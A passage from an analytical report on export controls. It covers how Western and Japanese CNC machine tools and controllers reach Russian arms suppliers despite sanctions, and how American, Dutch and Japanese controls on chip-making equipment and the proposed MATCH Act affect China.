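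Poland's development ministry told the reporters that it had issued nearly 4,000 export approvals for dual-use CNC machines since 2022, with Türkiye as the stated end user in nearly 600 cases. Türkiye has a large manufacturing industry of its own, so those approvals do not show how many machines were diverted. The reporters could not establish how the Pleszew machines had reached the Turkish brokers, but an official with both the Polish approvals and the Russian import records could look for matches by model and date. When the reporters asked the regional revenue office about exports of CNC machines and sanctions violations, it replied that it had no such data.

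DMG MORI said it had complied fully with export controls and sanctions and was not involved in illegal exports to Russia, but said it could not rule out third parties acquiring its machines and exporting them illegally.

### Foreign controllers on Chinese machines

Companies in coalition countries made the machines in these cases, and customs papers often name those companies. A German or Japanese controller inside a Chinese machine is much harder to find, because the papers may describe only the machine.

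In June 2026, StateWatch investigated this trade by studying Promoil, a machine-tool distributor in Perm. Promoil's 2025 sales proposals named Kalashnikov, the tank maker Uralvagonzavod and other arms producers as clients. In 2024, Promoil released 14 filmed interviews with customers for its 25th anniversary. The customers' workshops were full of machines under two obscure brands, SOLEX and STANZA. StateWatch compared model numbers and photographs, and matched these machines to ones from the Chinese builders NEWAY and TAIKAN and the Taiwanese builder Akira Seiki. On some machines, a sheet of paper covered the original logo.

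Most of the machines in the films had Fanuc controllers, and two had Siemens ones. Promoil's catalogue for February 2025 lists dozens, if not hundreds, of models, nearly all with Fanuc or Siemens controllers. The filmed customers mainly supplied larger manufacturers. RNK Engineering, for example, makes tooling for assembling armoured vehicles and aircraft, and another firm makes truck parts. The films are therefore better evidence about the arms industry's subcontractors than about the plants that assemble missiles.

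Steblivskyi and Liemienov published a longer account of the same investigation on UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government platform, using documents from the Cyber Force of Ukraine's armed forces. These publishers want tighter sanctions, and outsiders cannot easily check military documents. But Promoil made the films itself, as publicity. Two years earlier, C4ADS had also noticed what looked like an Akira Seiki machine making mortar-round fins at a Russian arms institute. A Russian customs declaration also supports their account. It shows that a company in the naval shipbuilding city of Severodvinsk imported a CNC machine from Xi'an in January 2025 for 3.39 million yuan, about $500,000. According to Steblivskyi and Liemienov, the company had ordered equipment with Siemens controls.

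The investigation identifies controllers by brand but does not trace any individual unit from the factory to a Russian workshop. StateWatch says that civilian Chinese machine-tool builders buy the controllers lawfully. This is probably true of most of the controllers, since those for fewer than five axes rarely need an individual licence. But a builder could also have used old stock or bought from a dealer, and each possibility would call for a different remedy.

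Siemens replied that it had not supplied sanctioned goods to Russia and had no direct commercial relationship with TAIKAN. This does not rule out a sale through a dealer, and Siemens did not mention the other two builders in its published reply. It promised to investigate any sign of circumvention but acknowledged that goods could reach Russia without its knowledge or consent.

Fanuc had not answered when the UNITED24 article appeared on 1 June. It later told StateWatch that it warns all customers against supplying Russia, requires a written commitment from them, and is prepared to drop any customer that breaks it. It would not discuss NEWAY or Akira Seiki, citing confidentiality. The three machine builders did not reply.

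### A sanctioned builder's machine at a Moscow fair

Another Fanuc controller turned up at Metalloobrabotka 2026, Moscow's main metalworking fair. It was on a machine from the Chinese builder Ningbo Blin Machinery, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* (November 2026). The EU had sanctioned the company in 2024, and Britain did so in 2025. A Russian company at the fair was offering DN Solutions machines, although the South Korean maker had announced that it was suspending deliveries to Russia.

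According to the article, nobody knows when Fanuc made the controller or how Ningbo Blin got it. Fanuc could have sold it before the sanctions, or a dealer could have sold it afterwards. EU and British sanctions do not by themselves bind a company selling from Japan, so even a recent direct sale by Fanuc may have been legal in Japan.

A serial number could resolve much of this uncertainty, because Fanuc could presumably look up when it sold the unit and to whom. Kongsberg's records helped the Norwegian police in a similar way, but Fanuc supplies standard products to far more builders than Kongsberg did, and its records may show only the first buyer.

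### Why the import totals differ

Published figures for Russia's dependence and its wartime imports seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | C4ADS | Imported share of the machine tools Russia obtained in the mid-2010s |
| Virtually all | StateWatch | Imported share of CNC machines before the invasion |
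| About 70% | Morozova and colleagues | Imported share of all CNC machines in Russia |
| Over 1,400 | Ukrainian services, in Morozova and colleagues | Machines, not all of them CNC, sent to 170 Russian factories in breach of sanctions since February 2022 |
| 979 | C4ADS | Shipments of cutting tools and accessories to one company |
| 259 | C4ADS | Shipments of one maker's machines from one Hong Kong company |
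| 48 | Morozova and colleagues | Deliveries from Türkiye of machines from one Polish factory |

The 70% and 90% figures can both be correct because a country's stock of machines includes old Soviet and Russian ones as well as recent purchases. The 979 shipments contained no machine tools.

The figure of 1,400 machines is probably well below the total. The supply lines that C4ADS documented for complete machines, including two smaller Turkish ones, carried at least 513 shipments in less than two years, though a shipment can contain several machines or only part of one. These lines served only a few importers and mostly exclude Chinese brands. The Ukrainian services presumably counted only machines they could trace to a particular factory, which makes their count more useful for judging military use but a poor measure of the trade.

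### What each countermeasure reaches

The EU and its allies keep a common list of high-priority goods, identified by customs code, that Russia needs for its weapons. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, said the list had 80 codes, mts.kg reports. Fifty cover goods found on the battlefield in Ukraine, and the other 30 cover materials that Russian arms factories need. A customs officer in a transit country can apply a code without measuring a machine's accuracy or counting its axes. But a machine's code does not identify who made its controller, and the officer's government must be willing to stop the shipment.

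A "no-Russia clause" is a term in a sales contract that forbids the buyer from re-exporting the goods to Russia. The EU requires one for sales of high-priority goods to most countries. Robert Socha, a sanctions lawyer whom Morozova and colleagues interviewed, says that an exporter should also search public sources for signs that the buyer might resell to Russia. The clause lets an exporter stop supplying a customer who breaks it, but it has less force against the next owner, who never signed it. When the goods are controllers, the contract also needs to extend the ban to any machine the buyer builds around them.

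Since 2024, EU companies have also had to make their best efforts to ensure that subsidiaries outside the EU do not undermine the sanctions. This rule could stop a German firm's Turkish or Chinese subsidiary from continuing trade that the parent has stopped. It does not cover independent Chinese builders, and it has little effect where the parent has lost control of the subsidiary, as Gühring says it has in Moscow.

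The EU banned the supply of industrial design and manufacturing software to Russian companies in December 2023. The ban covers CAD and CAM programs, which the nuclear suppliers' list does not cover, so in principle it affects every workshop that programs complicated parts. But copies that Russian firms already had will keep working, and unauthorised copies do not have to pass through customs. The ban probably does most harm by cutting users off from updates and technical support.

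Governments can also name individual companies. In April 2026 the EU added 60 more companies to its list for tighter export restrictions. The annex prepared for that decision, in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), names two Promoil companies, about three years after the United States imposed its own sanctions. Promoil buys from Chinese factories, so a ban on EU exports to it has little direct effect, but the ban may still make banks and suppliers more cautious.

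Naming the foreign suppliers could do more, but it is also more contentious. A July 2026 package added 51 companies, 24 in Russia and 27 in other countries, including China and Türkiye (KPMG, 2026). *21st package of sanctions*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), mentions CNC machine tools among other goods in connection with the foreign companies. China responded by sanctioning 14 European entities (Chiu, 2026).

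The EU has since targeted many more companies inside Russia. On 12 October it imposed sanctions on 826 arms-industry companies and 743 individuals, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). On 25 November it restricted trade with another 15 Russian entities and removed one from the list. The removed entity had stopped the conduct that led to its listing and had given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). Listing can therefore sometimes change a company's behaviour, though the EU removed only one entity while adding hundreds.

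### The EU's ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan

The EU has restricted machine-tool exports to Kyrgyzstan since April 2026, but less broadly than its announcement suggests. EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* describes a ban on "any computer numerical control machine", as well as radios. The law, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), lists only two customs codes, one for metalworking machining centres and one for network and communications equipment. Lathes, grinders and controllers shipped on their own have different codes, so the ban does not cover them. An exporter still may not send these goods to Kyrgyzstan knowing that they will go on to Russia, but officials would have to show where they were going.

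The Council based the decision on trade figures. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU were almost 800% higher than before the war, and its exports of these goods to Russia were 1,200% higher. The figures include electronics and many other goods, and Kyrgyzstan started from a low base, so the number of machine tools cannot be worked out from them. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for both flows to grow so much at once. O'Sullivan said that Kyrgyz industry did not use the goods.

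The EU created this power in 2023 but had never used it before. Hungarian and Slovak vetoes then held up the package containing the ban from February to April 2026, according to Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package*. Traders can reroute goods through another country much faster than that. The law firm Kinstellar notes that the EU could apply the same trade-data test to other countries, which would at least save time on the next case.

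Two campaign groups want a wider EU ban that would cover all exports of key high-priority goods to Kyrgyzstan (Freedom for Eurasia, *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports*, 2026). They have a good case for machine tools, because traders can get around a ban on machining centres alone by ordering lathes. If O'Sullivan is right about Kyrgyz industry, a wider ban would also cost the country little. A similar ban on exports to Türkiye would hurt thousands of real factories, and with a ban on exports to China, European and Japanese makers would lose one of their largest markets.

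### Pressure on the controller makers

Governments could disrupt the supply running through China by requiring a licence for any controller going to a builder whose machines keep appearing in Russia, so StateWatch exaggerates when it argues that only the controller makers can do so. But the makers could act sooner. As of June 2026, none of the three builders in the Promoil case was under American or EU sanctions, although Britain and Ukraine had sanctioned a Chinese subsidiary of NEWAY.

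Fanuc's written commitments have the same weakness as any end-use statement. A stricter controller maker could ask for the serial number and final customer of each machine before providing software support. It could also refuse new orders from a builder until the builder explained how its machines reached Perm.

The builder might then switch to a Chinese controller. One Russian dealer already advertises machines with controls from the Chinese maker GSK, as well as from Siemens and Fanuc. Russia would still get its machines, though perhaps with poorer motion control, and Siemens and Fanuc would lose business to a competitor. Their reluctance is understandable, and each has even less reason to act if the other would take its customers.

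### Higher prices and continued weapons production

The sanctions have almost certainly made good machines more expensive for Russian buyers. In June 2023 a Turkish company bought a used Hermle five-axis machining centre from a German maker of packaging machines for €124,500, or about $135,000. A week later a related company exported a five-axis machine of similar weight for €142,000, and Turkish records gave its destination as Kazakhstan. On 7 July a Moscow firm imported a Hermle five-axis machine from that related company at a declared value of about $673,000. If this was one machine, as C4ADS thinks possible, its price rose fivefold in 18 days. The recorded weights differ by up to 6%, and a declared price may be false, so the exact markup is uncertain.

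Promoil's net income rose sixfold in 2023, to 2 billion roubles, which suggests that middlemen are doing well. The increase could reflect higher prices, higher sales or both. Russia also has to use scarce skilled workers for procurement. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, quoted by Morozova and colleagues, estimates that roughly a hundred Russian military intelligence officers spend their days on product codes, price quotes and logistics.

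Some evidence also points to delays. In early 2023, GUT won two contracts from a manufacturer of surface-to-air missile launchers, which later sued it for breaching both. C4ADS suggests that trouble with GUT's Turkish suppliers may have been the cause. A Turkish broker told undercover reporters that importing new machines had become riskier and harder, mainly because sellers now wanted to know the final user. The broker offered them a barely used machine instead.

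Quality has probably suffered too, since buyers have had to accept older machines and more Chinese ones. Experts interviewed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant did not think China had become an alternative source of the most advanced machine tools. Even so, American officials believe that Russia is using Chinese CNC machines to make ballistic missiles. A less advanced machine is good enough for many weapons parts, especially if the factory can accept more rejected parts.

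None of this has stopped Russia's arms production, which rose sharply after the invasion. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that the sanctions failed to do what many supporters hoped. But rising output does not mean that the restrictions had no effect, because Russia already had a large stock of foreign machines. Kalashnikov, for instance, had rows of Japanese Okuma machines in 2017.

Suppose a country has 1,000 suitable machines, 50 wear out each year, and it wants 1,500 within four years. It needs about 175 new machines a year. If sanctions hold it to 100 a year, its stock still grows, but only to 1,200. Weapons output could rise by a fifth and still be 20% below the plan. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Russia seems to have the real ones, but they show why the controls would limit an expansion long before they shut down an existing factory.

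The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, has set a fairly modest aim for the latest sanctions, which is to make weapons production significantly harder, slower and more expensive (Xinhua, *EU adopts nearly 1,600 new sanctions listings targeting Russia's military-industrial complex*, 2026). For machine tools, there is good evidence that sanctions make production more expensive, but less evidence that they slow it. The evidence does not support an estimate of how many missiles or drones Russia was unable to build.

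Russia is also trying to replace the controllers. Companies in the Almaz-Antey group, which makes air defence systems, are developing substitute modules for an older Siemens controller that many plants still use. In May 2026 the former DMG MORI factory in Ulyanovsk exhibited copies of two Western machines with a Russian controller, the IntNC PRO. As with the first Leningrad grinders, an exhibition model is little evidence of reliability or production volume. In July 2026 Russian industrialists still admitted mixed results in replacing imports, with electronics and servo motors among the weak points, according to BFM.ru's *Импортозамещение — по-прежнему одна из главных тем форума «Иннопром»* (2026). One Promoil customer said it chose Fanuc because more specialists knew the system and it was easier to train existing staff on it.

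## Applying the method to chip-making equipment

Chip factories, known as fabs, build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. They use hundreds of machines, each doing one step of the work. Like machine tools, these machines are dual-use, keep working for decades, and contain subsystems that their makers buy from other firms. Since 2022 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of these machines to China.

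The link between tool and weapon is less direct for chip-making equipment than for a propeller mill. The equipment makes chips, the chips go into computers, and only some of those computers do military work. Most weapons use older kinds of chip that many factories can produce, so the case for control rests on the most advanced chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, a bill that would tighten these controls, states that applications such as artificial intelligence are "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". On the four-question test, military dependence is therefore harder to show for chip-making tools than for machine tools, but the answer on supply is much stronger.

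### How extreme-ultraviolet lithography works

A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern. It shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern, then shrinks the image and projects it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line it can print in a dense pattern is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process. In a single exposure, k cannot go below 0.25.

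| Type of machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Limit at k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| EUV, latest type | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

An immersion machine holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. EUV machines gain far more resolution by using a much shorter wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after ten mirrors less than 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). To make enough light, a powerful laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a glowing plasma.

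A fab without EUV can still make quite advanced chips by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another with an immersion machine. The patterns have to line up within a few nanometres, and the alignment error is called overlay. Printing this way takes more steps than EUV, and more of the chips fail. Refusing EUV machines to a country therefore raises the cost of its advanced chips and reduces their number, but does not prevent it from making them.

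### One supplier of EUV, several of everything else

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines. American national laboratories did much of the early research, and a consortium led by Intel paid for more of it in the late 1990s. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped pay for development. Fabs began using the machines for volume production only around 2019. Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors, Trumpf of Germany makes the laser, and ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer makes the light source. A competitor would have to find or build an equivalent of each supplier, then sell to a handful of customers who already own ASML's machines.

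The other main steps have more suppliers. Deposition adds thin films to the wafer, and etching removes selected parts of them. Inspection tools check for defects and measure the results of the other steps.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese makers include |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | none on sale |
| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | SMEE, in development |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | NAURA, Piotech |
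| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, NAURA |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse |

Nearly all the foreign suppliers are American, Japanese or Dutch, so three governments could in principle block exports together. But China can already replace some of the tools. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be good enough for advanced chips, or nearly so, though probably slower and in short supply. It finds no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines.

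The MATCH Act as introduced would write a chokepoint test into law. A tool or component would count as "covered" if officials found that no country of concern makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. These criteria are close to the quantity and quality checks that Watts and colleagues used for foreign availability. EUV machines plainly qualify, while some etching tools might not. The bill also names several tools that would be covered whatever officials found, including all immersion lithography machines, certain etching tools, and equipment for depositing cobalt.

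Exporters would lose a great deal. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. By comparison, the two Toshiba Machine contracts that caused anger in 1987 were worth about $28 million.

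### Toshiba's alleged chip plants

CoCom had to deal with the same problem. In 1988 an American congressman, Duncan Hunter, accused Toshiba and other Japanese firms of illegally building up the microelectronics industry of the Soviet bloc. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* reported what unnamed congressional sources said was in secret intelligence reports:

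- In 1979 Toshiba sold Czechoslovakia a complete chip factory, a deal of doubtful legality.
- In 1986 it sold East Germany a more advanced assembly line, which was clearly illegal.
- In 1987 it negotiated to supply East Germany with a second line, but Washington protested and stopped the deal before delivery.

Toshiba called the charges untrue. Pentagon officials said they could not prove that any of the deals had gone through, and a spokesman said they believed none had. The Pentagon had been the loudest accuser in the propeller-mill affair, so its doubts carry some weight. Hunter also made the charges while Congress was considering a ban on Toshiba's products. The allegations are therefore poor evidence of what the Soviet bloc obtained, but they show that American intelligence was already watching for sales of whole chip plants, the kind of transfer that the Bucy task force had ranked as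 the most effective.

### American, Dutch and Japanese controls since 2022

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld a licence since 2019. The wider restrictions began in October 2022, when the United States acted alone. Its rules listed certain tools and also worked like a catch-all, requiring licences for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were going to a Chinese fab that made advanced chips. The rules also barred American citizens and residents from supporting such fabs without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers.

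An American refusal could not do much without Japan and the Netherlands, and both governments followed within a year.

| Date | Government | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Listed tools, other goods for advanced Chinese fabs, and support by Americans |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chip-making equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | The better immersion lithography machines |
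| October 2023 | United States | More tools, including some older immersion machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Those older immersion machines, under Dutch licences |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of tool, some software, and 140 more companies |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection equipment |

The Dutch and American rules divide immersion machines by overlay, with limits of 1.50 nm for the better machines and 2.40 nm for the older group. Overlay, much like positioning accuracy in a milling machine, determines how closely the finished work will match the design. Limits on it have the same weakness, because ASML can see exactly which of its models need a licence, and a fab can improve its results after delivery with better measurement and more careful adjustment. The MATCH Act would drop the overlay limits and cover immersion machines "regardless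 of overlay or other performance characteristics". Officials would then need to establish only the type of machine.

ChinaTalk, writing in 2026, found no substantive update to the American rules on tools after December 2024. The Commerce Department's latest large rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and concerns chips and remote computing. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed a rule that would extend restrictions on listed companies to the firms they own, from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed Chinese firm may be able to buy through a subsidiary that is not itself on the list, if no other rule applies.

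### Why the new controls grew outside Wassenaar

The Wassenaar list has long covered EUV machines, because it includes any wafer lithography machine with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. It covers other lithography machines only if they can print features of 45 nm or less, as calculated by a formula that sets k at 0.35. For an immersion machine, the formula gives 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 50 nm, so the list does not cover it. Yet Chinese fabs have used such machines, with repeated exposures, to make chips far more advanced than that figure suggests.

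Every member would have had to agree to correct the limit, and Russia has vetoed additions since 2022. Although Russia was not the main target of the chip-tool controls, it could alone stop the other members from agreeing on a common rule for exports to China, which is not a member. CoCom's members never needed the Soviet Union's agreement on their list.

Governments responded by writing the same entries into their national laws. This was awkward for the EU, because its common list had until then included only items that the international bodies had agreed on. In November 2025 the EU added entries, which exporters call the "500-series", for items that Russia's veto had kept off the Wassenaar list. Entry 3B501 includes equipment for EUV lithography, dry etching, deposition, and growing crystal layers on wafers. The 500-series also includes some metal 3D printers, which are listed in the same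 chapter as machine tools.

The 20 November 2026 update widened 3B501. AEB lists additions for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, cleaning single wafers, EUV lithography and EUV masks. The Dutch government still decides ASML's licence applications, but a German or French supplier of similar equipment is now subject to the same list.

This approach is quicker than waiting for Russia to agree, but governments no longer have one Wassenaar text to copy. Governments that work from separate lists can easily describe the same machine in slightly different ways, and nothing obliges South Korea, for example, to adopt an entry because the EU has done so.

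### The MATCH Act and the dispute with the Netherlands

American lawmakers want the allies to go further and are prepared to force them. Members of the House introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China "can't make their own chips". This is an overstatement, because China makes large numbers of chips, some of them with its own tools.

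By July, supporters were trying to attach the bill and two measures on AI chips to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent supporters needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A senior House Republican released the text, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes its contents. The defence bill still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

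The bill would give American officials 150 days after it took effect to persuade the allies to match American restrictions on selling and servicing the covered tools. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to that country's exports. It could do so under the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In the April text, officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and the act would expire after five years.

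The December text names immersion lithography machines and some chip-bonding tools, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The text exempts existing fabs in China whose owners are based outside the countries of concern, so the new equipment controls probably would not apply to Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the equipment rules were weaker than in the original bill. The exemption cannot explain that difference, because the April text already contained it.

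The Dutch government objects mainly to the claim of authority. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them. Both remarks appear in People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper and has an interest in publicizing disputes among allies, but The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) also describes the Dutch parliament as united behind ASML.

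ChinaTalk cites an earlier attempt of this kind from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American firms and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. This was the dispute that cost Caterpillar its Soviet sales. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the allies would react less strongly this time, because they saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while the tool trade matters mainly to a few companies. The allies have also had years of negotiation and, in ChinaTalk's view, have already quietly accepted American authority in some smuggling cases.

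That may be right about the immediate reaction. But over time, a European or Japanese toolmaker that expected more such orders would have good reason to replace its American parts, which are the basis of the American claim.

### Lasers, optics and stages for Chinese toolmakers

A chip-making tool is made up of subsystems, many of which specialised firms sell to more than one builder. These subsystems include lasers, lenses and mirrors, vacuum pumps and valves, and stages (the moving tables that carry the wafer). A Chinese toolmaker that imports these parts is in much the same position as a Chinese machine-tool builder that imports a Fanuc controller.

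The United States has restricted the supply of parts to Chinese makers of listed tools since October 2022, but foreign suppliers can often fill the gap. In October 2025 a congressional committee on China recommended that the allies restrict components too. The MATCH Act as introduced would restrict them by buyer. Any site belonging to a toolmaker based in China would become a "covered facility", and officials would have to refuse licences to send it any item under American jurisdiction. The bill would extend that jurisdiction to foreign goods containing any controlled American content. It names ten toolmakers, including SMEE, NAURA and AMEC.

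Under a rule about buyers, officials would not have to define which components are worth controlling, a question the Nuclear Suppliers Group still has not settled. An ordinary vacuum valve would need a licence if NAURA were buying it, but not if a food-packaging firm were. Officials would instead have to watch for dealers and newly formed companies, a difficulty they already face with the machine builders whose products keep turning up in Russia.

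The bill also contains a power that no machine-tool control provides. If an ally has not matched American rules, officials could limit where its toolmakers export finished machines by restricting how they use essential components already under American authority. ASML's light sources, for example, come from California.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, objects that limiting sales will only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the same thing seems to have happened with machine tools. ChinaTalk adds that the market for chip-tool parts is full of unauthorised vendors, some working from leaked designs. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese firm, might be able to supply the excimer lasers that immersion machines need. ChinaTalk also found the bill's wording too vague to settle whether Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton could keep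 delivering replacement lasers for machines that ASML was no longer allowed to service.

Parts are probably easiest to replace where Chinese tools are already good, as in etching, and hardest in lithography. A narrow control on precision optics and light sources would therefore delay China more for each lost sale than a general ban on parts. It would also be easier for Germany and Japan to accept.

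### Keys that unlock a tool

Makers of chip tools, like makers of frequency changers, can limit a machine in software and sell a code that removes the limit. The American rules of December 2024 classify a software key under the same entry as the hardware or software it unlocks, so a key for a listed tool needs a licence wherever the tool would. The same package restricted some software that lets less advanced machines make advanced chips.

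This fills the gap that the nuclear suppliers' list leaves for machine-tool controllers. It also applies to renewals. If a tool's software licence runs for a year, the supplier's government can review the sale every year, provided that the machine actually stops without a new key.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A remote shutoff would be a stronger measure than a relocation detector because it would work even if the machine were never moved. It would not affect China's own fabs, which have no ASML EUV machines.

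### Servicing the installed machines

Refusing service is a much more powerful threat against a fab than against a machine shop. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate tools, change parts and prevent breakdowns. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work in advanced Chinese fabs, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies do it, even for machines they can no longer sell there. Servicing can provide up to 25% of a company's income, so the American firms complain about fairness as well as security.

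The MATCH Act would close this gap. Its definition of servicing includes remote work, training, software and firmware updates, and even sharing good maintenance practices. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the tools would be inoperable within a year.

That estimate depends on how often tools develop faults that only the maker can repair. Suppose each tool has such a fault once every three months on average, and each stopped tool yields enough parts for three repairs, as in the earlier example of a weapons plant. One fault in four then stops a tool for good, and half the tools will have stopped after 12 × ln 2, or about 8 months. If local engineers can fix most problems, and faults that only the maker can repair occur once every two years, the same calculation gives 8 × ln 2, or about 5.5 years. Both intervals are invented, but the experts' prediction is plausible only if the true interval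 is close to the shorter one.

ChinaTalk doubts that it is. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. They would stay in China if ASML and Tokyo Electron left, and the fabs could hire them at higher pay. The fabs would have more trouble getting spare parts. Immersion machines also need frequent adjustment to hold their overlay, so the first effect of a ban would probably be more rejected chips, some time before machines began to stop.

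### Six weeks without chip-design software

Engineers design advanced chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which arranges billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. Three companies dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence of the United States, and Siemens, whose EDA business is also American. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told them they needed licences to supply China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal in which China eased its restrictions on rare-earth exports.

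EDA software resembles the CAM programs that the nuclear suppliers' list leaves out. It looks like a better chokepoint, since it has fewer suppliers and its users need frequent updates to match each fab's latest process. But the six-week interruption was too short to test this. Copies already in use kept working, and an advanced chip takes a year or more to design, so any effect would hardly show in the finished products.

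The episode is more informative about bargaining. Synopsys later blamed the restrictions in part for weak business in China, while Chinese EDA firms gained a strong argument for customers to switch to them. A government that imposes a control and then trades it away warns the buyer but denies it little. Washington also had to give up the restriction to obtain something that China controlled, which suggests that neither side could use its chokepoint without harming itself.

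### What China has bought and built

China's purchases of chip-making equipment rose after the controls began, from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. This does not mean that the controls failed, because most of the money went on tools for older kinds of chip, which the rules largely left alone, and some went on stockpiling before the rules tightened. Under the MATCH Act, an official who postpones the deadline must explain how to prevent more stockpiling in the meantime.

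Chinese toolmakers have gained from the demand. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring fabs to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic makers, with exceptions where no domestic tool was good enough. The exceptions matter most in lithography. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was testing a domestic immersion machine, but a machine at the testing stage is some years from dependable production.

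In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The team reportedly used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, which would make the prototype partly a product of diversion.

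The Il'ich works in Leningrad took several years to go from making its first good grinders to making them in quantity, and an EUV machine is far more complicated than a grinder. ASML took more than a decade to turn its early EUV machines into dependable ones. But the Chinese team knows that the design works, has hired people who helped build it, and has more money than any Soviet factory did. A few Chinese EUV machines around 2030 would not be surprising, though making enough to supply a large industry would take longer.

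China has meanwhile made steady progress with immersion machines. In December 2025, the research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei phone processor and concluded that SMIC had made it with an improved process, roughly of the 5 nm generation but less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. (Generation names are labels and do not match any dimension on the chip.) TSMC had been producing 5 nm chips in volume since 2020. Huawei followed its earlier processor with the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026, according to People's Daily.

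The evidence therefore points to a delay of several years at the leading edge. It is hard to say how much of that delay the controls caused, because China was already behind before 2022. Of the controls, the refusal to sell EUV machines is the most likely to have had a real effect, since Chinese chipmakers had the money and tried to buy them. Outsiders also learn little from a chip launch about how many chips the fab had to discard, and repeated exposures should do the most harm by increasing that number.

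### Where chip tools differ from machine tools

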